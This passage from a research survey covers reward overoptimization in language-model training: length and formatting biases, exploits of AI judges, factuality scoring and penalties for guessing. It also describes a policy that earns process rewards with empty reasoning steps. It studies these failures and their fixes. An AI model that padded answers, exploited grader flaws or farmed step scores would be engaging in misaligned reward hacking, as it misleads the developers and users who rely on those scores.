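Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Calculus shows that with best-of-n sampling, further optimization starts to do harm at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the harm starts at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of 6 answers gives a gold score of about 0.8, and picking the best of 1,400 gives the maximum, 1.25. Picking the best of 24 million would bring the gold score back down to 0.8, even though that answer would have the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula for the gold score from data for n up to 1,000, and it also predicted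 their results for n up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved, independent noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. A systematic error, such as rewarding length that no longer helps the reader, could produce a fall. The curves don't show which errors the policies exploited.

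Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better policy at any given KL distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to them did not reduce the overoptimization and may have worsened it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticizes earlier research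 for often taking the proxy as given. Its theory treats the amount of preference data and the distance the policy moves as two separate budgets.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons: WebGPT, in which people chose between answers; Stack, in which technical answers are ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, which pairs answers that a model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful.

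The researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. They also repeated the training with a score based only on length in place of the reward model. The win rates below are against the model before this training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
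| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before and after standard training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, standard training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, 98% of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because answers there were already near the length limit. On all three datasets, a reward that ignored an answer's content did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons.

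Longer answers did not always win more often. The length score was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target L and falls on either side. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so answers of 78 and 234 tokens both scored 0.5. The resulting policy averaged 118 tokens, 18 more than the starting model. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but had a win rate of 48%. Training on the length score without the KL penalty gave an average of 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

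The researchers also say that optimizing for length may be legitimate, because a longer answer may be more informative. The win rates can't show how often longer answers were more informative, since they came from simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, that may themselves favor length. The experiment is better evidence that the reward models added little beyond what a target length could supply.

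A reward model's accuracy on the original comparisons helps explain why. On WebGPT, it picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, while always picking the longer one would have been right 55.7% of the time. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that the reward model stayed nearly undecided on most of them. Where it became confident, it was mostly following length, even when that led it to the wrong answer, so the main thing it had learned was the data's weak tendency to favor longer answers.

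### Length and formatting in evaluation

Evaluations that compare pairs of answers also favor longer answers. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, which by definition scores 50% against itself, scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

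Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The log-odds of a win are modeled as the sum of three terms, for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term flattens out as the difference grows, since a tenth extra paragraph should matter less than the first. The researchers then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, which estimates what it would have been if both answers had been equally long. Suppose that for some instruction the model and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is +0.6. The raw win probability is then 55%, and the corrected one is 40%.

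With this correction, the baseline model's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benefit was less even for other models, and Claude 2.1's scores, which spanned 15 points before the correction, still spanned 12 afterwards. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. The corrected ranking of 38 models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

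*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can give a poor estimate for a model that doesn't produce both short and long answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The length correction also doesn't protect against other weaknesses in the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction. It won 76.9% of comparisons before the correction and 86.5% after it. The reply exploited a flaw in how the judge read its input, and the correction then raised the program's score because the reply was short.

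Formatting can also raise an answer's score. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found bold text in 43% of winning answers on AlpacaEval and 17% of losing ones. The gap was smaller on Chatbot Arena, where people vote, with bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Because the formatted answers might also have had better content, the researchers took answers with a given format, removed only the formatting, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions. It picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time.

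Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons without lists, and it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time, which is about neutral. When they added pairs in which the version with a list was always labeled better, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Policies trained against biased reward models used more lists and bold text. The effect was strongest when the reward model scored new answers throughout training, because the policy could keep adjusting to what scored well.

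### Charging for length, or separating it out

The obvious correction is to penalize each token. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the new policy won only 44% of comparisons against standard training. A larger KL penalty also shortened answers on WebGPT, but it lost to standard training on all three datasets.

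Correcting the data worked better in one case. The researchers removed comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On Stack, the policy's answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, hardly better than chance. On RLCD, reward still had a 0.62 correlation with length, even though the data no longer favored longer answers overall.

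Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove length from the reward model itself. Their model has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score and a length score. Training asks three things of them:

- The sum of the two scores should predict which answer people preferred.
- The length score should correlate with the number of tokens as closely as possible.
- The quality score should have no correlation with the number of tokens.

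After training the reward model, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. The length head accounts for the part of people's choices that length predicts, so the quality head does not have to.

Chen and colleagues ran many training settings and compared the best score each method got at each length, because win rate alone would have favored wordier policies. A length penalty improved results by this standard, and ODIN improved them more without adding a penalty that needed tuning.

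ODIN assumes that any link between length and preference is an error, and that the link is linear. Two papers from 2025 each drop one of these assumptions.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They keep the length head and add a third head, which reads the question and decides how much the length score should count. Their tests on WebGPT compare this with the earlier corrections:

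| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

The uncorrected model was right less than half the time on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. ODIN corrected many of these errors, but it made so many new ones on the other pairs that its overall accuracy fell. Weighting length by the question gave the best overall accuracy, by one percentage point, but was still wrong on almost half of the pairs in which the shorter answer was better. The new policy won 37% of comparisons against the policy from the uncorrected reward model and lost 28%, with GPT-4o as the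 judge. Bu and colleagues add that some models and datasets did not show the length problem in preliminary experiments.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, drop the assumption that reward rises linearly with length. They train a small network to predict an ordinary reward model's score from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores no longer follow that prediction. In their data, the reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200. Beyond that, they could not distinguish the effect from noise. A correction that subtracts the same amount for every token would therefore penalize long answers too much. This also limits the earlier calculation for an answer 500 tokens longer, since a real reward model may stop rewarding length well before that.

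Zhao and colleagues' correction raised accuracy from 58.7% to 67.4% on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, while ODIN reached 60.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%, because the new model could no longer rely on length in the more common pairs where people preferred the longer answer. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, the new model's picks had the highest length-controlled win rate, although ODIN's were shorter. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are independent of length, because people sometimes ask for detail and often value it.

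Correcting one bias can leave another in place or strengthen it. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several biases, but not those towards formatting. Its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. They then adapted ODIN's two heads to formatting and reduced another model's preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little loss of accuracy. This required a program that counts list items, just as ODIN needs a token count. Developers therefore have to know which feature the model over-rewards before they can separate it out.

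### Length under AI judges in 2026

By 2026, developers often used a strong language model to score answers directly, without first training a reward model on human choices. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a system in which an AI agent chooses how to score each question. The agent can write a program to check answers in mathematics and code, or find a suitable reward model online for conversation. Feng and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each, with GPT-5 as the judge in the comparison runs.

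The paper reports that models trained on the judge's scores consistently wrote 30% more than models trained partly on rule-based checks. The gap appears larger in its published averages. The Llama model averaged 203 tokens under the judge, 43% more than the 142 it averaged under the agent's rewards. The Qwen model averaged 1,462 tokens under the judge, 48% more than its 986 under the agent's rewards.

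Despite their longer answers, both judge-trained models scored the same as or lower than the models trained on the agent's rewards on all four mathematics tests. They scored higher in conversation, where the judge-trained Qwen model got 78.3 and its counterpart got 74.8. But GPT-5 also awarded those scores, so they can't show whether a different reader would value the longer answers. The training runs also differed in ways other than how they treated length, so the experiment doesn't prove that all the extra text was padding.

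The growth is still hard to attribute to old, weak reward models, because GPT-5 was a much stronger judge than the reward models of 2023. Judges that grade against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) can also encourage longer answers. Training for reasoning can lengthen the working a model does before it answers, though for partly different reasons.

### Two answers of the same length

Even a perfect length correction would not make a reward depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose the correction subtracts an amount from the reward model's score that depends on the question and the length of the answer. If a true answer and a false answer to the same question are equally long, the correction subtracts the same amount from both, so a false answer that scored higher before the correction still scores higher after it. This holds even if the amount is a non-linear function of length or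 varies with the question.

When two answers differ in length, correcting their scores for length can help or harm the true one. Suppose a short answer scores 1.0 and a long one scores 1.5, of which 0.8 is for length. The correction lowers the long answer's score to 0.7, so the short answer ranks first. This is an improvement if the short answer is true and the long one is false, but it ranks a mistake first if the short answer is confidently wrong and the long one explains the matter correctly.

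ODIN and the methods that followed it retrain the reward model, which may also change how it scores qualities other than length. The retrained model still learns from the same comparisons, which show which answer someone preferred but not whether anyone checked it. To reward a true answer over a false one of the same length, developers need a verifier that checks the answers' claims.

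## Counting facts and correct answers without charging for wrong ones (2023 to 2026)

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict is of little use to a developer. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to grade. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them one by one. An answer's FActScore measures precision, as the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports.

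Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the facts against Wikipedia. Precision, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which searches the web. Those systems are long out of date, but two patterns in the results matter when considering whether to reward length. Precision was lower for more obscure people, falling from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. It also fell towards the end of each biography, probably because the best-known facts come first and early mistakes lead to later ones. Further facts are therefore likely to be less reliable than the ones a model has already given.

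FActScore does not measure recall. A biography consisting of one true fact scores 100%, and the score leaves out refusals, so ChatGPT could have scored closer to 80% by refusing to write about people who weren't famous. Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SAFE, which *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes. A model splits the text into claims, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops the irrelevant ones and checks the rest against Google Search results. The final score combines precision with a form of recall.

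### Precision, recall up to K, and F1@K

True recall would require a list of every fact that belongs in the answer, and for most questions nobody has one. SAFE's score uses a target number of facts, K, instead. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

- precision is P = S/(S + N);
- recall up to K is R = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K;
- F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if the answer has no supported claims.

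The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either precision or recall is low. Suppose K is 64 and two models answer the same question:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall up to 64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 30 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.625 |
| Answer B | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Answer B scores much higher, although it contains ten times as many unsupported claims. Whether it is the better answer depends on how much an unsupported claim harms the reader. If each supported claim earns one point and each unsupported one loses L points, A scores 30 − 2L and B scores 60 − 20L, so B is better when L is below 5/3. A historian looking for leads, who will check each one before using it, should prefer B, because it offers twice as many good leads and the 20 bad ones only take time to rule out. A patient reading about drug doses should prefer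 A, even though it leaves a lot out, because a quarter of B's claims are unsupported and the patient can't tell which.

F1@K does penalize errors, but not much. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(S + N + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. This threshold is 31% for A and 42% for B. Since no answer can score above 1, the threshold never passes 50%, so within this range F1@K always penalizes an error less than a one-point deduction would.

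Once the answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise any further, so another claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim so far. A model that gives its surest claims first therefore does best to stop at that point.

The choice of K can also decide which answer scores higher. With K = 32, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.86. Song and colleagues set K for each subject area to the median number of claims in the answers of the models they tested, so the target would rise if all the models became wordier. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this kind of score, but sets K to the median number of supported claims and uses GPT-5 to check claims.

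### What the checker counts

A count of claims also depends on how the checker divides up the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE could turn one remark about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A model could raise its count by choosing wording that splits into more claims, without telling the reader anything more. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and is designed to split text less finely. When three people compared the two methods' lists, they preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments.

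VeriScore's "unsupported" category also includes claims that may be true, because it combines claims that search results contradict with claims for which the results are inconclusive. Human annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that the results supported 176 and contradicted only 9. The other 135 were inconclusive, often because the results didn't mention some part of the claim. If B's 20 unsupported claims divided in the same proportions, search results would contradict only one or two of them. Some of the rest might still be false, but a high penalty for unsupported claims would partly punish the model for stating facts that are hard to look up.

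### Training on checked claims

Using such a checker as a reward is harder than using it to grade a finished model, because training requires checking every sampled answer. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, taking 100 seconds, to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) ran these steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds, which made it practical to train on the results directly.

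Their motive was that models trained to reason at length seemed to make more factual errors. On six sets of questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B, its non-reasoning counterpart. But it gave more supported facts per answer, 27.3 compared with 21.9. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred QwQ's less accurate answers 68% of the time, so a developer looking only at the judge's preferences would have seen a clear improvement.

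Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward was

F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW.

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, but each further fact adds less than the one before. In the third, W is 1 if a model acting as judge prefers the answer to the one the untrained model gave, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and the judge's preference count. Varying them gave these results, averaged over the six sets, with GPT-4o judging the final answers against the original model's:

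| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
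| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In Chen and colleagues' table, rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims and cut unsupported ones by more than half. Their introduction warns that such a reward could lead the model to say very little, since one certain fact is easier to produce than fifty. The "+ 1" in the first term may partly explain why this didn't happen. An answer with one true fact scores only 1/2, while one with fifty true facts scores 50/51, so even the precision reward slightly favors longer answers.

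The problem was that correct facts could be irrelevant. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Those facts could all pass the check, which tested only whether claims were true, not whether they helped answer the question. The extra reward for detail made this worse. Precision and the number of supported facts both rose, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. These more detailed answers lost even though AI judges usually favor longer ones, as the length experiments showed.

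Adding the judge's preference to the reward brought the win rate back above 50%, and putting more weight on detail pushed it down again. Unsupported claims also rose because of how the reward is calculated. If an answer has 40 claims and 30 are supported, the precision term alone makes adding another claim raise the expected reward when that claim is at least 73% likely to be right. With λ = 0.1, that threshold falls to about 65%.

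The study has no human ratings, but the researchers used different models for checking in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy merely learned the quirks of one checker. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach. It scores answers against a checklist of facts prepared before training, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

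### Lists of emotions

Models can also pad a list when the reward already includes precision. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of the person in a video clip, with no set vocabulary. People had labeled each clip with one or more emotions. Because "happy" and "joyful" should count as the same answer, the scoring program groups words using five published "emotion wheels", removes duplicates, and calculates an F1 score from the groups that match.

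The trained model produced long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms don't affect the score, while every further word is another chance to match a label. They are right about synonyms for emotions already on the list, but a word from a wrong group lowers precision, so wrong guesses carry a small penalty. With any F1 score of this kind, a guess is worth making when its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. At the model's final score of about 68%, a new emotion was worth adding if it had roughly a one in three chance of being right. The long lists did lower the model's score on tests that covered only whether a speaker's sentiment was positive or negative, because the model added finer emotions where one plain word would have been enough.

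*AffectGPT-R1* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that the researchers removed the KL penalty from training because it held the score down. Removing the penalty may have made it easier for the lists to grow.

Lian and colleagues tried three remedies, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the list is longer than the list of true labels. If there are m true labels and the model gives n words, the factors are 1/(n − m + 1), m/n and log m/log n. The table shows how much of the reward survives when a clip has three true labels, along with the scores on 532 test clips:

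| Penalty | 6 words | 12 words | Score, single run | Score, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 68.39 | – |
| log m/log n | 61% | 44% | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 |
| m/n | 50% | 25% | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 |
| 1/(n − m + 1) | 25% | 10% | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the score by less than a point, so the extra words had been adding almost nothing. The strictest also led to what the researchers call reward degradation, and they recommend the other two. The repeated runs show no clear difference between those two. The logarithmic penalty is supposedly the mildest, but if a clip has only one true label, log m is zero and a single extra word removes the whole reward.

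These penalties count words, whether or not the words are right. They work here because the developers know how many labels each clip has. A developer can't set m without knowing how many facts a good biography contains, or how many faults a document has.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

On short factual questions, most tests count only right answers, so guessing can raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads models to keep guessing even after developers have worked hard to reduce false claims. In 2025 they looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included SWE-bench, where a software patch either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and they suspect that an honest "I don't know" would score below a fair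 answer with some invented details.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that creating more tests for false claims won't be enough. They compare the problem with a model that begins too many answers with "Certainly". One test can cure that habit, because no other test rewards the word. But the nine tests that developers already use to compare models reward guessing, so a model that learns to decline does better on the new test and worse on those nine. They would therefore change the scoring of the existing tests.

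They would do this by stating the confidence threshold and the matching penalty in each question. School examinations offer a precedent. The American SAT and GRE used to deduct points for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance examinations have too, with the rule printed in the instructions.

Previous tests that penalized wrong answers usually didn't state the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues object that developers then have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model that suits one penalty will be outscored under another. The order of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA changed in this way. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every setting by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check it by comparing a model's right and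 wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

### How training treats "I don't know"

Scoring can teach guessing much more directly when developers use it as a training reward. Chen and colleagues used a common method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

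Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Two answers are right, four are wrong, and twice it says "I don't know". Without a penalty the average reward is 0.25, and with a penalty of 1 it is −0.25. Each kind of answer then compares with the average as follows:

| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.25 | −0.75 |

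Training with the penalty makes the model more likely to decline this question, whereas training without it discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a false answer. On an easier question, with five right answers, one wrong answer and two refusals, the average reward under the same penalty is 0.5, so training discourages the refusals. The penalty can therefore teach a model to decline hard questions without declining everything.

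This works only if some of the samples are refusals. If the model always answers, the update has no refusals to reinforce, however large the penalty, so developers may first have to teach the model to decline by other means. *I-CALM* (2026) lists explicit abstention outputs and changes to the reward among the ways researchers train models to abstain. Its own method states the payoffs in the prompt of a finished model, without further training, so it can also help people who can't retrain the model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training a policy to abstain with letting the model answer and then using a calibrated confidence score to decide which answers to keep.

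### Objections to a stated penalty

A model may respond to a stated penalty without following it, a distinction made in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated scoring rules in open models. A model that declines more often when a prompt mentions a penalty may just be more reluctant to answer in general. To comply, it must decline the questions on which its chance of being right is below the threshold and answer the others. The four leading models that scored below zero under penalties of 3 and 9 had all been given the scoring rule.

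The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues don't try to match the penalty to the harm an error does, because that harm varies so much. They think even random thresholds would do, provided the question states them. Such thresholds are enough to test whether a model can adjust its caution, but not whether it is cautious enough for a particular hospital or law firm, which would still have to choose its own threshold.

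Another limitation is that the scoring allows only three grades, which are right, wrong and "I don't know". If someone asks for a birthday and the model knows only the season, "sometime in autumn" is a better reply than a made-up date or "I don't know", but the scoring has no grade for it. It also treats a date that is one day off the same as one that is off by a century. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that three grades are at least an improvement on just right and wrong.

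Long answers are harder to penalize fairly. Kalai and colleagues' framework can treat an answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say that counting degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a model can write a biography with 30 claims, each independently 95% likely to be right. The chance that all 30 are right is only about 21%, so even a penalty of 1 for the whole answer would make it better to write nothing. Developers would have to penalize individual claims instead, which brings back the difficulties of splitting answers into claims and checking them. With a penalty of 1 per unsupported claim, Answer B still beats Answer A by 40 points to 28, but with a penalty of 3, A wins by 24 to 0.

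A penalty for wrong answers makes mistakes in the answer key more harmful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a right answer can fail to match the key because the key omits a valid alternative. Suppose this happens to a tenth of right answers. Under a penalty of 3, a model should then answer only when it is more than 83% sure, instead of the intended 75%. Under a penalty of 9, meant to set the threshold at 90%, even an answer that is certainly right has an expected score of zero, so answering never scores better on average than declining.

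## Paying for reasoning steps and long reasoning (2024 to 2026)

Developers can check a mathematical solution more easily than a biography, because a program can compare the final answer with a key. But that comparison gives a model little to learn from. A solution may have dozens of steps, and the comparison doesn't show which ones were wrong. If every sampled solution to a hard problem fails, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Some developers therefore scored each step as well, for the same reason earlier developers rewarded agents for partial progress.

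The step scores usually come from a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct, given the steps before it. An outcome reward model estimates only whether the final answer will be right. Process reward models first proved useful in best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged. When the scores are used to train that model, it can learn to write whatever steps score well.

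### Adding up the step scores

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of the rewards in an attempt. Suppose a solution has K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, each between 0 and 1, and C is the reward for a right final answer. The policy then maximizes

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + C.

No score is negative, so an extra step can raise the total but never lower it, which is the same defect the checked count has. A score of 0.12 means that the step is probably wrong by the process reward model's estimate, but the step still adds 0.12 to the total.

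In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this reward on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. (A different Gao measured reward model over-optimization.) To label steps for the process reward model, they had a larger model finish each partial solution eight times. They counted the latest step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. An empty step after a sound one can pass this test because the larger model can ignore it.

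Before training, the small model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a set of problems from American high school competitions. After training that rewarded only right answers, it solved 30.6%. With step scores added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and fell further in later passes. Adding an outcome reward model's score instead of the step scores left accuracy at 30.6%, probably because the answer key already gave the same information more accurately.

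One solution shows that the policy had learned to collect rewards for steps that contained no mathematics. The problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", and each of these empty steps scored at least 0.96. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards added up to 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had at least 140 steps. A right answer was worth only 5 points in these experiments, and the policy could earn more than that with 34 empty steps at 0.15 each.

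The process reward model scored the opening steps incorrectly, but it gave the empty steps low scores, which was roughly right. The problem came from adding the scores up, because each empty step still raised the total slightly.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Suppose a solution has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The policy can add 20 empty steps that score 0.15 each, or it can repeat one of its good steps 20 times, at 0.9 each time. The result depends on how the developers combine the scores:

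| Rule | Four steps | With 20 empty steps | With 20 repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 6.5 | 21.5 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Clip at 0.8 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Averaging the scores discourages the empty steps but slightly favors the repeated ones. Subtracting a fixed penalty for every step has a similar weakness. With a penalty of 0.2, an empty step no longer raises the total, but a repeated step still adds 0.7. A penalty large enough to stop the repetition would also make every useful step lower the total. Gao and colleagues tested both rules on solutions they had padded by hand, and found that each could still score some padded solutions above the original.

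They proposed two replacements, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero, so a step with score r receives min(r − η, 0). With η = 0.8, all four original steps receive 0 and each empty step loses 0.65. The total penalty for eight empty steps is then larger than the reward for a right answer. No step can add to the policy's reward any more, and any step that the process reward model scores below η lowers it, even if the step is a genuine part of the reasoning.

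Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns nothing, because the reward for the final answer covers it, and the one before it keeps its full score. The four original steps earn 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.9. If 20 empty steps follow, the original four earn 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.75. The next 18 steps earn 0, and the last two earn 0.15 and 0, so the total is still 0.9. From any step k before the last, the later scores cancel:

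(r_k − r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} − r_{k+2}) + … + r_{K−1} = r_k.

Each step therefore gets credit for its own score and the final answer, but not for the number of steps that follow. Later scores cancel much as potential-based bonuses do, but each step keeps its own score, so the theorem about the best policy doesn't apply.

Delta stops padding from raising the reward but doesn't penalize it. Clip penalizes empty steps but also lowers the return of the good steps before them. When developers apply Clip and then Delta, the loss of 0.65 falls on the empty step, and the credit for earlier steps stays the same.

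In the experiments with the small model, Clip reached an accuracy of 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%. All three prevented the collapse, but none did much better than the 30.6% from rewarding right answers alone. Gao and colleagues then trained five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding the corrected step scores changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose its most probable next token, and raised it by 0.4 to 1.8 points when the model sampled at random. Gao and colleagues describe these gains as consistent. Most of the changes were improvements, but differences this small may partly reflect chance.

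### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) judge a solution by its lowest step score. They point out that programs that choose between finished solutions usually do the same, because one false step can ruin a proof or calculation. Their training method, PURE, assigns the lowest score as the return for every step up to and including the worst one, and zero for the steps after it.

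A wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number illustrates the difference between training on the sum of the step scores and training on their minimum. The solution's first three steps describe a plan and the next six carry it out. The process reward model scored the plan highly and gave negative scores to the incorrect calculations. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect calculations less likely, so the easiest way to increase the reward was to plan and never calculate. Training on the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

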